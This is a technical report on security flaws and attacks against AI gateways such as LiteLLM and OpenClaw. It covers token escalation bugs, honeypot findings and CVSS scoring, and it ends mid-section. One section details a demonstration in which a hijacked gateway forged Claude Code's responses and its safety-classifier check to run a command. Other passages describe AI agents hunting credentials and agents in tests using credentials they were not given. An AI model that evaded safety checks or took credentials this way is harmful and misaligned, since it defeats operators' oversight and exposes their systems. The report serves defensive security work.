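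Normally, a release also needed approval from an account tied to a physical device in LiteLLM's office. The company had relaxed that rule earlier in the week to speed up releases, so the attacker could start the release with one stolen token and approve it with another. Wang concedes that an attacker with the owner's token could have removed the rule anyway. The company believes the attacker used separate identities to leave fewer suspicious entries in the logs.

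The malicious version reached PyPI at about 11:40 UTC on 21 October, and the company had it frozen there by 13:23. The container images stayed up for almost another hour while staff woke the people who could remove them. *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) cites Wiz's figure of about 49,000 downloads. The number of victims is probably lower, because automated systems may download the same package many times. No affected organisation had publicly confirmed a breach by 26 October.

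The attacker could do most of this damage without exploiting a flaw in the agent platform, because the leaked key let them log in and the platform held a far more powerful GitHub token than it needed. A narrower token would have limited the attacker's access even though the company had forgotten to revoke the master key.

### Altering a model's responses

An attacker who controls a gateway can also change what passes through it. Encryption protects a model's response between the provider and the gateway and between the gateway and the application, but the gateway has to decrypt the response to read it. The Hacker News (2026) describes the ability to rewrite responses as a more serious risk than data theft.

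Obsidian Security demonstrated this attack on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Claude Code runs on a developer's computer and uses tools that a model selects, such as a program that edits files or runs commands. In the demonstration, it reached the model through a LiteLLM gateway that the researchers had already taken over. It was in auto mode, in which a classifier decides whether each action is safe so that the developer does not have to approve every one.

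The researchers installed a callback, which is code that LiteLLM runs on every request. When the developer typed "hello", LiteLLM forwarded it to the model, but the callback replaced the model's response with an instruction to run a command. Claude Code submitted the command for its safety check, which also went through LiteLLM, and the callback altered the information in that check to make the command appear acceptable. Claude Code then ran the command, which gave the researchers remote control of the developer's computer. The callback removed the forged instruction from the next request so the model provider would not see it.

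The model behaved normally and received no malicious instructions. This was therefore not prompt injection, and training the model to resist such instructions would not have helped.

The safety check failed because it used the same compromised connection as the command it was assessing. A check that ran on the developer's computer or reached the provider by another route would have been harder to manipulate. A developer who approved each command might also have noticed that a greeting had produced an unexpected command. The demonstration therefore does not show that a compromised gateway can take over every connected agent, since an agent without tools could pass on false answers but could not run commands.

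Anyone who runs a relay between an agent and its model can carry out the same attack. Obsidian Security warns especially about unknown resellers of cheap model access, who can read and alter their customers' traffic without breaking into anything.

### Changes that outlast a patch

A software update replaces the faulty code but generally doesn't undo any changes an intruder made to the operator's settings and accounts. An OpenClaw owner who installed version 2026.1.29 after an attack like Levin's would have closed the original leak, but the fix as described would not have turned command approvals back on.

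On LiteLLM, an intruder with administrative rights can create a new virtual key or give another account the proxy administrator role. Both actions look like ordinary administration. The new key or role does not depend on the stolen credential, so an operator who replaces only the master key may leave the intruder with access.

Custom guardrails can persist in the same way. An intruder could register one that runs on every request, and upgrading to a version with a better sandbox would not show the operator who added it. The new sandbox might stop the guardrail from starting programs, but a malicious guardrail could still interfere with requests and responses, because filtering them is a guardrail's normal job.

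Callbacks are harder to find because LiteLLM loads them from its configuration file and does not show them on its administration page. An operator who checks only that page would miss the callback in Obsidian Security's demonstration. An attacker who can run code as root may also have altered LiteLLM's program files, so Obsidian advises operators to check the deployed code as well as the accounts, guardrails and callbacks.

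An operator also has to deal with the credentials the attacker copied. After the October attack, LiteLLM's company removed every member from its GitHub organisation except one account it was confident the attacker had not touched. It also began revoking every token for its internal systems and outside suppliers, whether or not it had evidence that the attacker had taken them.

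## How a limited token gains administrative rights

An OpenClaw token with only the pairing scope lets its holder manage devices, including approving new ones and replacing or revoking their tokens. It does not let the holder change the gateway's configuration. But until version 2026.3.11, a thief could turn a pairing token into an administrative one through CVE-2026-32922, a flaw in how OpenClaw replaced tokens.

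### Replacing a token with a stronger one

OpenClaw gives every paired device its own token, which an operator can replace, or "rotate". The rotation request names the device and can list the scopes the new token should have.

According to Corgea's *OpenClaw*, a copy of the project's advisory, the gateway checked that every scope requested for the target device's new token was among those an operator had approved for that device. It did not check whether the caller held those scopes.

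Suppose a thief has a pairing token, so S = {pairing}, and the gateway's owner has a laptop approved for administration, so A = {admin}. The thief requests a new token for the laptop with R = {admin}. Because R ⊆ A, the gateway issues an administrative token to the thief, who could previously only manage devices.

The comparison must also account for scopes that imply others. In OpenClaw, administrative scope includes reading, writing, pairing and managing command approvals, while write scope includes reading. An administrator can therefore issue a token with only pairing scope, even though the set {admin} does not contain "pairing". Pairing scope does not imply administrative scope.

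The fix kept the old condition and added R ⊆ S. The table shows the results of both versions of the check for the thief's request and three others.

| Caller's scopes (S) | Approved for the device (A) | Requested (R) | Old check (R ⊆ A) | New check (R ⊆ A and R ⊆ S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pairing | admin | admin | allows | refuses |
| pairing | admin | pairing | allows | allows |
| admin | admin | read | allows | allows |
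| admin | read | admin | refuses | refuses |

OpenClaw's *fix(gateway): enforce caller-scope subsetting in device.token.rotate*, the code change that closed the flaw, includes a test of the thief's request. In the test, a device is approved for administration but has a token with only pairing scope. The device uses that token to request an administrative one for itself, and the gateway must refuse. Before the fix, an operator gained little protection by giving a trusted device a deliberately weak token, because anyone who stole the token could use it to obtain the device's full rights.

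If a request lists no scopes, the gateway copies those of the device's existing token. A thief could use this to get an administrative token without asking for one, so the fix also compares the copied scopes with the caller's.

The old condition came from *fix*, a code change that repaired an earlier flaw in token rotation. Rotation had not limited the new token to what an operator had approved, so someone could rotate the token of a read-only device and receive an administrative one. The change kept a lasting record of each device's approved scopes and refused requests that exceeded it. Its contributors, coygeek and mbelinky, put the check in the function that stores device tokens. That function received the device's details but not the caller's scopes, which may be why they overlooked the caller.

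To exploit the remaining flaw, an attacker needed a token with pairing scope and a paired device approved for administration. The owner's computer would often meet the second requirement. GitLab's *GHSA-4jpw-hj22-2xmc* (2026) dates the advisory to 13 March, 16 days before NVD's *CVE-2026-32922* (2026) appeared.

### The subset rule

The condition R ⊆ S is the subset rule: nobody can issue a token with rights they do not themselves hold.

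The rule still works when an attacker uses one token to get a second, and the second to get a third. Each new token can have at most the scopes of the token used to get it, so none can have a scope outside S₀, the scopes of the first token. The condition R ⊆ A gives no such guarantee, because A describes the target device and may include rights that the attacker never had.

The limit on the device is still useful because, without it, an administrator's program could give a device more rights than anyone had approved, which would make the approval step pointless. A new token's rights should therefore stay within both sets (R ⊆ S ∩ A). According to OpenClaw's *Devices*, rotation now applies both limits to callers who are not administrators.

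The subset rule contains a stolen token only if every function that issues rights applies the rule. The gateway must also identify the caller's real scopes, add none while handling a request, and require administrative scope for every administrative action. OpenClaw has had flaws in each of these areas.

### Approving a device instead of rotating its token

Approving a device also grants rights, because the new device receives a token. Averlon's *GHSA-hf68-49fm-59cq* describes a flaw in the approval function that closely resembles the one in rotation. A caller with pairing scope could approve a device that was requesting administrative scope. An attacker could submit a request from their own device and approve it with the stolen token, without needing to find an existing administrative device.

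OpenClaw's developers fixed this in version 2026.3.22 by comparing the requested scopes with the approver's. But operators could also approve a device with a chat command, which did not pass the caller's scopes to the approval function. The function's check then had nothing to compare the requested scopes with, and the function approved the device anyway. GCVE's *GHSA-HC5H-PMR3-3497* (2026) explains that this reopened the escalation until version 2026.3.28.

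GitLab's *CVE-2026-42422* (2026) records that the rotation function could also issue a token for an operator or node role that nobody had approved for the device. The approved set A therefore has to cover the device's roles as well as its scopes.

### Claiming rights before approval

The subset rule is useless if callers can choose the value of S. The gateway should treat the list of scopes in a client's first message as a request. If it accepts the list as fact, a caller who claims administrative scope will pass every later comparison.

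OSV's *GHSA-553v-f69r-656j* (2026) describes a flaw in OpenClaw versions 2026.2.22 to 2026.2.24 that let a client with the gateway's shared secret claim operator scopes, including administration, before anyone had approved its device. The client could present a new device identity that it had created and signed itself. The signature proved only that the client held the new device's key. Version 2026.2.25 required pairing for these connections, apart from some existing exceptions for the control page.

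How much an attacker gained is debatable, because the shared secret already gave its holder full operator permissions on some web interfaces. The flaw mattered most to operators who relied on device approval as a second barrier in case the secret leaked.

A similar mistake affected gateways behind a trusted proxy, a separate server that checks users' identities and forwards their requests. According to OSV's *GHSA-48vw-m3qc-wr99* (2026), some control-page sessions without a device identity could keep self-declared privileged scopes. The developers fixed this in version 2026.3.22.

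Attackers could also change a request while it was waiting for approval. OpenClaw uses a temporary bootstrap token to set up a new device. Corgea's *OpenClaw* explains in its entry for CVE-2026-53862 that someone with a pending bootstrap token could reuse it to request broader scopes. An operator still had to approve the request, but one who expected a modest request might have approved it without noticing the change.

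### Widening rights inside the server

A gateway can determine the caller's scopes correctly but then give the request more rights while handling it. OpenClaw's plugins, add-ons that extend the gateway, can create their own web addresses, or routes. When a request arrives at one, the gateway authenticates the caller and assigns scopes to the plugin code that handles the request.

OSV's *GHSA-qm2m-28pf-hgjw* (2026) explains that, in CVE-2026-35669, every plugin route that used the gateway's authentication ran the plugin's code with administrative scope, whatever scopes the caller had. A client with a limited token could therefore gain administrative rights within the plugin's code by sending it a request. The client did not receive a new token or need to request extra rights.

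The risk depended on which plugins were installed, since a caller could use only the functions that a plugin exposed on its route. An attacker would probably have gained little from a plugin that returned a status page but could have gained a lot from one that changed settings on request. Version 2026.3.25 kept the caller's limits in place.

The developers had recently fixed a related problem in version 2026.3.11. In earlier versions, plugins that started subagents (agents that work on part of a task) sent gateway requests through an artificial operator account. GitLab's *GHSA-xw77-45gv-p728* (2026) notes that this account always had broad administrative scopes. An outside request to such a plugin could therefore trigger administrative actions without passing the gateway's usual authorisation.

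Some developers run internal code under an account with full rights because the code often needs to act when no person is connected, and full rights prevent unexpected refusals. But once an outside request can start that code, the caller can effectively act with the account's rights.

A smaller version of the plugin-route problem remained after the March fixes. In CVE-2026-42429, a trusted proxy could forward a request with only read scope, but the plugin route would handle it with write scope. OSV's *GHSA-4f8g-77mw-3rxc* (2026) gives 2026.4.8 as the fixed version. Write scope falls short of administrator rights but is enough to direct the agents.

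### Administrative effects through ordinary commands

An attacker may not need administrative scope if an ordinary command can make an administrative change. OpenClaw's message function requires only write scope, but the gateway runs some commands in messages without calling a model. One of these commands edits the allowlist, which determines who may message an agent through a channel such as Telegram.

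OSV's *GHSA-94pw-c6m8-p9p9* describes how the gateway handled an allowlist command in CVE-2026-35621. The gateway confirmed that the caller had write scope, accepted the message and marked the sender as authorised to use commands. The allowlist command checked for that mark but not for administrative scope, then edited and saved the configuration. The gateway would have refused if the same caller had tried to edit the configuration directly.

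An attacker with a write token could add their own account to the allowlist without becoming an administrator, even though OpenClaw reserves that change for administrators. The change would remain in the configuration after the owner revoked the token, so the attacker might continue to instruct the agent through an ordinary messaging app.

There is good reason to treat this as a vulnerability, even though scopes on OpenClaw are only guardrails among trusted users. GitLab's *GHSA-vqvg-86cc-cg83* (2026), a companion advisory about the same command, reports that comparable commands for changing the configuration, plugins and tool servers already required administrative scope. The developers had set that requirement themselves and missed one command. The mistake was present from version 2026.1.20 until they fixed it in 2026.3.24.

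In CVE-2026-41359, a caller with write scope could use the gateway's function for sending messages to change Telegram settings and the stored configuration of scheduled jobs, both of which OpenClaw reserves for administrators. Wiz's *CVE-2026-41359*, an AI-generated analysis, attributes the flaw to a missing check in code that saves Telegram message destinations back to the gateway's settings. If that is right, the attacker could change only part of the configuration.

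In OSV's *GHSA-767m-xrhc-fxm7* (2026), the maintainers confirm the escalation but similarly describe it as narrow, because it required a valid login and affected only particular settings. They fixed it in version 2026.3.28.

The problem continued after developers added administrative checks to individual commands. OpenClaw applies different rules to commands from its own clients and from outside messaging channels. GitLab's *GHSA-hw9r-h9mr-4jff* (2026) explains that a message from a limited gateway client could inherit the route of an outside conversation. The gateway then evaluated the client's command under the rules for outside channels, so the client could bypass checks for administrative or approval scope. The developers fixed this in version 2026.5.18, almost two months after the allowlist repair.

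### LiteLLM's roles

LiteLLM had the same problem with keys and roles. Its `org_admin` role ranks between ordinary users (`internal_user`) and proxy administrators (`proxy_admin`), and manages one organisation on the server. An organisation, such as a company department or subsidiary, can contain several teams. Organisations are available only in the enterprise edition, so users of the free edition mainly rely on teams to separate groups.

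A person has a default role for the whole server and can have another within an organisation, so an ordinary user of the server may be an administrator of their own department. When a company runs one gateway for several departments, the distinction between `org_admin` and `proxy_admin` should keep one department's administrator away from the others' keys and prompts.

In versions before 1.83.10, an `org_admin` could gain administrative rights by exploiting one flaw, CVE-2026-47102. An `internal_user` first had to exploit CVE-2026-47101, which involved a restriction on virtual keys.

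### A restriction that also granted access

LiteLLM assigns a route to each of its functions, such as calling a model, creating a key or editing a user. A user's role determines which routes they may reach. A virtual key can also have a list of allowed routes, which is meant to restrict it further. For example, a company could create a key that can call models but cannot manage other keys.

If a key has a list of routes, it should work only for routes that are both on that list and permitted by the owner's role. LiteLLM made two checks, but together they did not enforce this rule.

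As Obsidian Security explains, the role check first looked for the requested route in P. If the route was not there, the check looked in L and accepted it if it found it. This check therefore allowed every route in P ∪ L, the routes in either set. The list check then required the route to be in L. The result was:

(P ∪ L) ∩ L = L

The calculation no longer included the owner's role, so an ordinary user's key could reach any administrative routes in L. If L contained only routes that the role permitted, the list still worked as a restriction and nobody would notice a problem.

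This was more dangerous because ordinary users could write the list, not only administrators. When a user created a key, LiteLLM checked that the key would belong to that user, but stored the requested list unchanged without comparing it with the user's own permissions. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-47101* (2026) identifies this missing comparison as the flaw. The user could enter a wildcard, a pattern that matched every route on the server.

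In LiteLLM, the subset rule would require L ⊆ P when a user creates a key. OpenClaw's rotation flaw broke the same rule, but LiteLLM's flaw was easier to exploit because the user did not need to find a device with greater rights.

The functions that update keys, regenerate keys, and create keys for automated services stored the list the same way. LiteLLM's developers had to find each function, and the complete fix took three code changes. They could also have changed the role check so that a list never granted access. That would have dealt with every key at once, but it might have broken keys that administrators had deliberately given extra routes.

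### From ordinary user to administrator

CVE-2026-47102 was in the function for updating a user's record. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-47102*, LiteLLM prevented users from editing other people's records but let them edit any field in their own, including their role. The function for updating several users at once had the same flaw.

An `org_admin` already had legitimate access to the update function and could use it to change their own role to `proxy_admin`. An `internal_user`'s role did not permit access to that function, but the flaw in key lists let them reach it anyway.

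An attacker with an ordinary user's key could first create another key for that user, with the update function on its list. The new key would pass the role check and the list check. The attacker would then use it to set the role in the user's own record to `proxy_admin`. The update function would confirm that the record belonged to the caller and save the new role.

The whole account would then have administrative rights, and so would the originally stolen key, unless that key had its own restrictive list. Deleting the suspicious new key would leave the changed role in place.

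The attacker needed a user's record to promote, so a leaked key without an owner would not have worked in the same way. LiteLLM's team permissions can also control whether ordinary users may create keys. Removing that permission would have blocked the simplest first step, though the attacker might have been able to use the similar flaw in key updates instead.

Obsidian Security reported the flaws on 19 February 2026. LiteLLM stopped ordinary users from setting route lists on new or updated keys on 9 April, and version 1.83.10 restricted the role field on 22 April. Version 1.83.14 fixed the remaining problems with key lists on 25 April, 65 days after the report. The public CVE records appeared on 21 May.

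Preventing users from writing new lists may not remove lists already in the database. An operator who upgraded from a vulnerable version therefore has reason to look for ordinary users' keys that allow administrative routes, as well as for unexpected administrators.

### Checking at the route and in the function

Obsidian Security traces the chain to a recurring assumption in LiteLLM's code that an earlier step had already checked the caller's rights. The developers wrote the role check as though someone had approved the key's list, and the update function as though the role check had kept out anyone who should not change a role. Each check was partial, and none tested whether the user was allowed to grant these rights.

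A check at the route can't by itself tell harmless requests from administrative ones, because it usually considers only which function the caller wants. The same function may let users change their display name or make themselves administrators. In OpenClaw, a harmless question and a command that edits the allowlist both arrive through the message function. The code that performs the action has the details needed to tell them apart.

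Callers can also reach a function by a route its developers did not expect. In the allowlist flaw, OpenClaw protected the direct route to the configuration but not the route through chat. OSV's advisory for that flaw recommends requiring administrative scope immediately before the command edits and saves the configuration, so that the check applies to anyone who reaches that code by any route.

LiteLLM's February patch for custom guardrails put an administrator check inside the functions that run guardrail code. This kept ordinary users from using those functions even though the flaw in key lists was not fixed until April.

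The route check is still worth keeping because developers can forget to protect one function among hundreds, and a safe default on the route can cover the omission. It also keeps unauthorised callers away from complicated code that may contain other bugs. But developers can assign the wrong permission to a route, as OpenClaw's developers did for the function that approves nodes. OSV's *GHSA-67mf-f936-ppxf* records that the function accepted write scope, when it should have required pairing scope and, for nodes that can run commands, also administrative scope. A separate check in the function could have caught that mistake.

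Developers could reduce the duplication by putting the administrative check in one shared function that saves the configuration. Every command that used the function would then get the same protection, without developers having to remember the check each time. However, the gateway sometimes saves settings for its own maintenance, with no user behind the request, so the function would need an explicit exception that outside callers cannot use.

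The function also needs reliable information about the caller. OpenClaw's rotation fix treats a missing list of caller scopes as an empty list and issues no scopes. The device-approval function, by contrast, went ahead when the chat command failed to supply the caller's scopes, which let a user with only pairing rights approve administrator access.

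## What has been observed in attacks on AI gateways

In 2026 an attacker broke into a company's LiteLLM gateway, searched it for the master key and the model providers' keys, and set up the server to mine cryptocurrency. Microsoft investigated the break-in. Most other observations come from honeypots, decoy servers that researchers put online to record what attackers do.

### Break-ins on real systems

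*When AI infrastructure becomes the target* (Gund and Maniath, 2026) describes the LiteLLM case and two others that Microsoft investigated. The attacker probably got into LiteLLM by combining two flaws. One, CVE-2026-42271, was in the function for testing an MCP tool server before saving its settings. LiteLLM started whatever program the submitted settings named, on the gateway's host. eSecurity Planet's *Wiz Finds Active LiteLLM and MCP Attacks Targeting AI Infrastructure* (2026) lists the affected versions as 1.74.2 up to but not including 1.83.7.

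An attacker needed a valid LiteLLM key to exploit that flaw on its own. But CVE-2026-48710, a flaw in the web framework Starlette, could let a request bypass the login check in some configurations. Together, the two flaws let an outsider with no token run programs on the host. Microsoft is highly confident that the attacker came in through the exposed gateway, but says only that the evidence is consistent with the use of these two flaws.

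The attacker's code first read the gateway's environment variables and picked out anything that looked like a secret, such as provider keys, the master key and the database login. It sent these to the attacker's server and had two backup methods for sending them. Another program, disguised as a system service, looked for rival criminals' mining software. The attacker removed the rivals' scheduled jobs and tuned the processor for mining.

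The attacker used the database login to copy the tables that hold LiteLLM's model settings and virtual keys. Control of the host may have exposed the salt key needed to decrypt the provider keys in those tables. The attacker also added an SSH key, a credential for remote logins, to an account on the server, and a LiteLLM update would not remove it.

In the demonstrations against OpenClaw, researchers stole a token and used it to run code. Here the attacker ran code first and then looked for the master key, so tighter limits on the gateway's tokens would not have stopped the theft. Microsoft does not describe anyone logging in with the stolen key, but it would have worked until the operator replaced it.

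In the second case, an attacker broke into RAGFlow, a system that answers questions from an organisation's documents, and added code that copied each new model-provider key as someone entered it. The code reloaded whenever RAGFlow restarted. An operator who replaced a misused key before cleaning the server would have given the attacker the new key too. Microsoft could not determine which flaw the attacker had exploited, and it saw no mining on that system.

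The third system was Kestra, which runs automated workflows. Microsoft believes the attacker used CVE-2026-49869, a flaw in Kestra's login check, to create a workflow that ran commands. Kestra's server could also control Docker, which ran the containers on that machine. The attacker used this access to read environment variables from the other containers, without needing a flaw in their software.

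Microsoft's report establishes that attackers have compromised real AI control planes and describes the order of events in detail. It does not name the affected organisations or estimate how many others attackers reached. Its three cases were selected, so they cannot show how common such break-ins are.

### Attacks on Wiz's decoys

Wiz ran decoys of LiteLLM and several other AI services and analysed 90 days of attacks on them. *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* reports that attackers used both CVE-2026-42271 and CVE-2026-59822, the flaw that made LiteLLM accept meaningless tokens. Some tokens were a single character long. In the requests that Wiz describes, attackers explored the gateway by asking which models it offered, and there was no sign of data theft through a connected tool.

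Attackers using CVE-2026-42271 submitted settings for a fake tool server. When LiteLLM tested it, the fake server downloaded and started mining software, then replied as a real tool server would, so the test appeared to succeed. It also deleted its installation files while the miner kept running in memory, so an operator who searched only the disk might have found very little.

Mining is a fairly mild outcome for a flaw that gives control of the host. Wiz notes that other researchers have linked the ransomware group Qilin to attacks that combined this flaw with the one in Starlette. The US cybersecurity agency added CVE-2026-42271 to its list of exploited flaws in June 2026.

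After gaining access to a decoy, some attackers read LiteLLM's master key from the running program's memory. This required knowledge of how LiteLLM works internally, though a ready-made tool could have supplied that knowledge. A secret manager would not have prevented this, because the gateway has to load the key into memory to use it.

In the same sessions, the attackers checked which models the gateway could reach. On decoys that accepted the example master key from LiteLLM's setup guide, they used it to ask the model to identify itself. The answer could help an attacker decide whether to steal the provider's key, use the model through the gateway, or move on.

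The Wiz study is good evidence that attackers use these techniques, but it gives no basis for ranking them because Wiz does not say how many attackers it saw or how often each method worked.

### AI agents that search for keys

ARTEX is an open-source tool that uses AI agents to simulate attacks so that companies can find their weaknesses, but criminals have also adopted it. Google's *ARTEX and Friends*, published on 30 October 2026, advises companies on defending against attackers who use ARTEX and similar tools.

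Moses reports on Amazon's security blog that MadPot, the company's worldwide decoy network, captured requests from ARTEX agents between 3 October and 5 November 2026. The requests included the agents' operating memory from attacks that criminals were running. An agent normally sends its memory to the model that directs it, so the attackers had probably mistaken the decoys for model services they could use for free.

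That reading fits *Pirater pour survivre* (Baba Aissa, 2026), which describes attackers who steal keys to AI models and use them to power their own agents. Their targets included LiteLLM and Dify, a platform for building AI applications, according to Application Security Standards' *AI Agents Target LiteLLM and Dify for API Keys*. The captured memory is more direct evidence of the attackers' aims than a failed login would be, but little is known about which organisations lost keys.

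Another MadPot decoy posed as an MCP server with tools that appeared to supply cloud credentials and run commands. *AWS Caught an AI Agent Running a 94-Step Hack in 12.7 Minutes* (Faisal, 2026) reports that an AI agent read the list of tools and identified the credentials tool within 348 milliseconds. Within ten seconds it had tested the fake credentials and opened a second connection. It carried out 94 actions in 12.7 minutes, including setting up scheduled jobs to keep its access and listing the cloud account's users and storage.

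The decoy made this easy by offering strangers a tool that returns credentials, which a well-designed server would not do. The timing still shows how quickly an agent can go from reading a tool's description to obtaining a working login when one is available.

*Un agent IA a tenté de pirater un faux serveur d'AWS* (Boero, 2026) reports that attempts against AI systems across MadPot rose by about 800% in six months. Automated tools let one person make far more attempts, so the number of attackers did not necessarily rise by as much.

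The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks* (2026) draws on investigations and reports to the FBI rather than on decoys. It lists the use of newly discovered credentials among the signs of an attack by AI agents. The notice covers government and other critical sectors and does not give the number of attacks that involved AI gateways. During tests, AI agents have also sometimes used credentials they were not given, without an attacker directing them.

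### Planted credentials

*Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys*, by the pseudonymous security researcher hrbrmstr (2026), describes an experiment that planted canary credentials on decoy web servers. These credentials are valid but carry no permissions, and they alert their owner when someone uses them. Over six days from 29 August, machines at six addresses in Google's cloud stole 53 sets of Amazon cloud credentials according to the post's summary, or 52 according to its main text.

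The machines searched for ordinary cloud credentials and for the settings files of AI coding tools, which can contain model-provider keys. They also varied the user-agent name in their requests, often using that of an AI company's web crawler. An operator who allowed crawlers through by name alone would have let these requests in.

On 29 August, a machine in Tokyo took 17 sets of credentials. Ten seconds later, it used them to call Amazon Bedrock, a service for running AI models. It made 19 calls, all to the cheapest text-generating model Amazon sold. On 3 September, a machine in Brussels also made a call ten seconds after a theft.

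hrbrmstr gives the delay for only these two thefts, and their 20 calls are fewer than half the number of stolen credentials. The experiment therefore shows that a thief can test a credential within ten seconds, but not that this happened to all 53. A separate group that used some of the planted credentials asked about limits on sending emails and text messages, so not everyone was after AI models.

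Amazon refused every model call because the credentials carried a rule that denied all actions, so it is unknown what the thieves would have done next. They might have wanted to resell the access, use it themselves, or find out what else the account could do. It is also unclear whether the six addresses belonged to one person or to several people sharing a tool.

Ten seconds is too short for a person to read an alert and revoke a credential before its first use. The rights the credential already carries and any automatic limits determine what the thief can do at that moment.

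### What decoys leave out

Decoys are a good way to record attackers' methods and speed. Zenity's *Proof Over Prediction* describes a decoy network that received nearly 10,000 attack attempts and recorded attackers exploiting a critical LiteLLM flaw within five days of its disclosure. An operator who patches once a month would probably have installed the fix too late to prevent such an attack.

In *What You Don't Know Can Hurt You*, Zenity Labs describes spreading its decoys across several cloud providers and regions. If the same request reaches all of them, the sender is probably scanning the whole internet, while a request to only one may have a narrower purpose.

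Counting attempts on decoys can't show how many real gateways attackers have compromised. One attacker may make thousands of attempts, and many real gateways are on internal networks that internet-wide scanning does not reach. A careful attacker targeting a particular victim may never touch a decoy.

The studies also provide little evidence about how much roles and scopes would have helped. A decoy that accepts the example master key gives the visitor full administrative rights, so there is nothing to gain by escalating. The canary credentials allowed almost nothing, which stopped their thieves completely, but a key in normal use needs enough permissions to be useful. Researchers could learn more by planting keys with different roles on otherwise identical gateways and comparing what the thieves could do.

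### Stolen model access and control of the gateway

A thief with an ordinary virtual key or a provider's key may be able to use AI models without controlling the gateway, and the victim pays. Security researchers call this LLMjacking. It can be expensive, but it does not by itself let the thief change an agent's permissions or run programs on the gateway.

Several independent groups have found evidence of model access being stolen. In *Operation Bizarre Bazaar*, Cohen and Fogel (2026) recorded 35,000 attack sessions in 40 days on a decoy run by the company Pillar Security. They traced one operation that resold stolen access through a marketplace. Zenity found attackers using hijacked AI services to run their own agents against other organisations, which could make the owner of the hijacked service look like the source.

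In real thefts, attackers have also sought access to AI models. Martin reports that within about four and a half hours of the malicious LiteLLM release being uploaded in October 2026, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon cloud credentials to see which AI models the credentials could reach. According to Wang, the attacker who had taken over LiteLLM's own agent platform before that release was also mainly looking for model-provider tokens when searching the company's other internal systems.

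Documented takeovers of control planes are fewer but described in more detail. They include the LiteLLM and Kestra break-ins that Microsoft investigated and the attack through LiteLLM's agent platform. In the last of these, the attacker logged in with a leaked master key and went on to control the company's software releases. This is the clearest observed case of an administrative token leading to control of other systems.

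An attacker can also start with limited rights and escalate. Sysdig investigated an intrusion that began with test credentials in public cloud storage. The account could read and change some of the company's small programs in Amazon's cloud, but had only restricted access to AI models. The attacker went on to gain administrative access. This happened in a cloud account, so it does not show how often attackers escalate through a gateway's own roles.

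Theft of model access is therefore better documented than takeover, but this is probably due in part to how researchers collect evidence. Decoys can easily offer a model to steal, but few are connected to a company's real agents and business accounts. None of these accounts describes an attacker turning off an agent's approval prompts or rewriting a model's responses, as researchers did in their demonstrations, but an attacker would have little reason to try either on a decoy with no working agents.

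## How the CVSS score of a token flaw is calculated

Operators deciding which gateway flaw to patch first usually start with a severity score. Most advisories give one from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10. Scores from 7.0 to 8.9 are rated high, and scores of 9.0 or more are rated critical. FIRST, a US non-profit that supports computer security response teams, maintains the system. Versions 3.1 and 4.0 are both in use.

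An analyst produces a base score by answering a fixed set of questions about the flaw, known as the base metrics, and a calculation turns the answers into a number. For a token flaw, the analyst first has to decide whether the attacker needed the token beforehand, which makes the flaw harder to exploit and lowers the score, or obtained it through the attack, which makes the token part of the damage.

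### The token as a precondition or a result

CVSS 3.1 has eight base metrics. Attack Vector, Attack Complexity, Privileges Required and User Interaction describe how hard the flaw is to exploit. Confidentiality, Integrity and Availability describe the damage to data and service. Scope records whether the damage spreads beyond the part of the system that contains the flaw.

Privileges Required measures the rights an attacker must hold before the attack. The value is "none" for an outsider, "low" for someone with a basic user's rights, and "high" for someone with administrative control. The three impact metrics cover only the damage the attack adds. In FIRST's example, an attacker who can already read data exploits a flaw and gains the right to change it, so the analyst should count the loss of integrity but not the loss of confidentiality.

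In CVE-2026-25253, the OpenClaw flaw that leaked a token through a link, the attacker started with no rights, so Privileges Required is "none" and the stolen token counts as damage. In CVE-2026-32922, which turned a pairing token into an administrative one, the attacker needed the pairing token first, so Privileges Required is "low" and the damage is the rights that the pairing token lacked.

FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0* (2023) excludes how an attacker obtains credentials from the Privileges Required metric, so a flaw that requires a pairing token gets the same score whether the likely attacker is a thief or a dishonest colleague. The score therefore doesn't measure how easily such tokens leak.

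There are two exceptions. An account that anyone can create generally doesn't count as a required privilege if attackers can give themselves the rights they need during the attack. The flaw in Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent, which needed only a free account, seems to fit. Analysts also shouldn't count an unchanged default credential as a required privilege, which would apply to LiteLLM's example master key.

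CVSS rates only vulnerabilities, so an administrative token that leaks without a software flaw gets no score. The master key that leaked from the LiteLLM company's agent platform led to the takeover of its software releases, but an operator who ranked dangers by CVSS score would not have listed that key.

### How much of a stolen token's power to count

An analyst scoring a flaw that leaks a token could count only the leak or everything the token allows. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 3.1 User Guide* compares two cases. In the first, a web server reveals its administrator's password to a remote attacker, but nobody knows whether the attacker has anywhere to log in. The analyst should count only the loss of confidentiality, which gives a score of 7.5. In the second, a low-privileged user of a computer obtains the same password and can log in with it. The analyst should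 count full damage to confidentiality, integrity and availability, which gives 7.8 even though the attacker needs local access.

The analyst therefore has to be confident that the attacker can use the credential. MITRE's *CVE-2026-25253* (2026) rates the impact on confidentiality, integrity and availability as high. This is reasonable because two research teams had logged in with the stolen token and run commands. If MITRE had counted only the leak, the score would have been 6.5 instead of 8.8.

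MITRE also set the attack vector to "network", although most OpenClaw gateways accepted connections only from their own machine. FIRST advises this value whenever an attack needs a network connection to succeed, and gives the example of a local program that an attacker tricks into sending data to an outside server. OpenClaw's control page could similarly be tricked into sending its token to an outside server. An operator who rated the attack as "local" because the gateway accepted only local connections would have got a score of 7.8, which is one point too low because the attack could start from any website.

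### The version 3.1 formulas

Each answer has a fixed weight. A higher exploitability weight means an easier attack, and a higher impact weight means worse damage.

| Metric | Weights |
|---|---|
| Attack Vector (AV) | network 0.85, adjacent network 0.62, local 0.55, physical 0.2 |
| Attack Complexity (AC) | low 0.77, high 0.44 |
| Privileges Required (PR) | none 0.85, low 0.62, high 0.27 |
| Privileges Required if scope changes | none 0.85, low 0.68, high 0.5 |
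| User Interaction (UI) | none 0.85, required 0.62 |
| Confidentiality (C), Integrity (I), Availability (A) | high 0.56, low 0.22, none 0 |

The exploitability part multiplies the first four weights:

Exploitability = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI

The damage part starts with an impact sub-score (ISS), which combines the three kinds of damage:

ISS = 1 − (1 − C) × (1 − I) × (1 − A)

If scope is unchanged, the rest is simple:

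Impact = 6.42 × ISS

Base score = Exploitability + Impact, up to a maximum of 10

If scope changes, the impact formula is different and the total gets a further increase:

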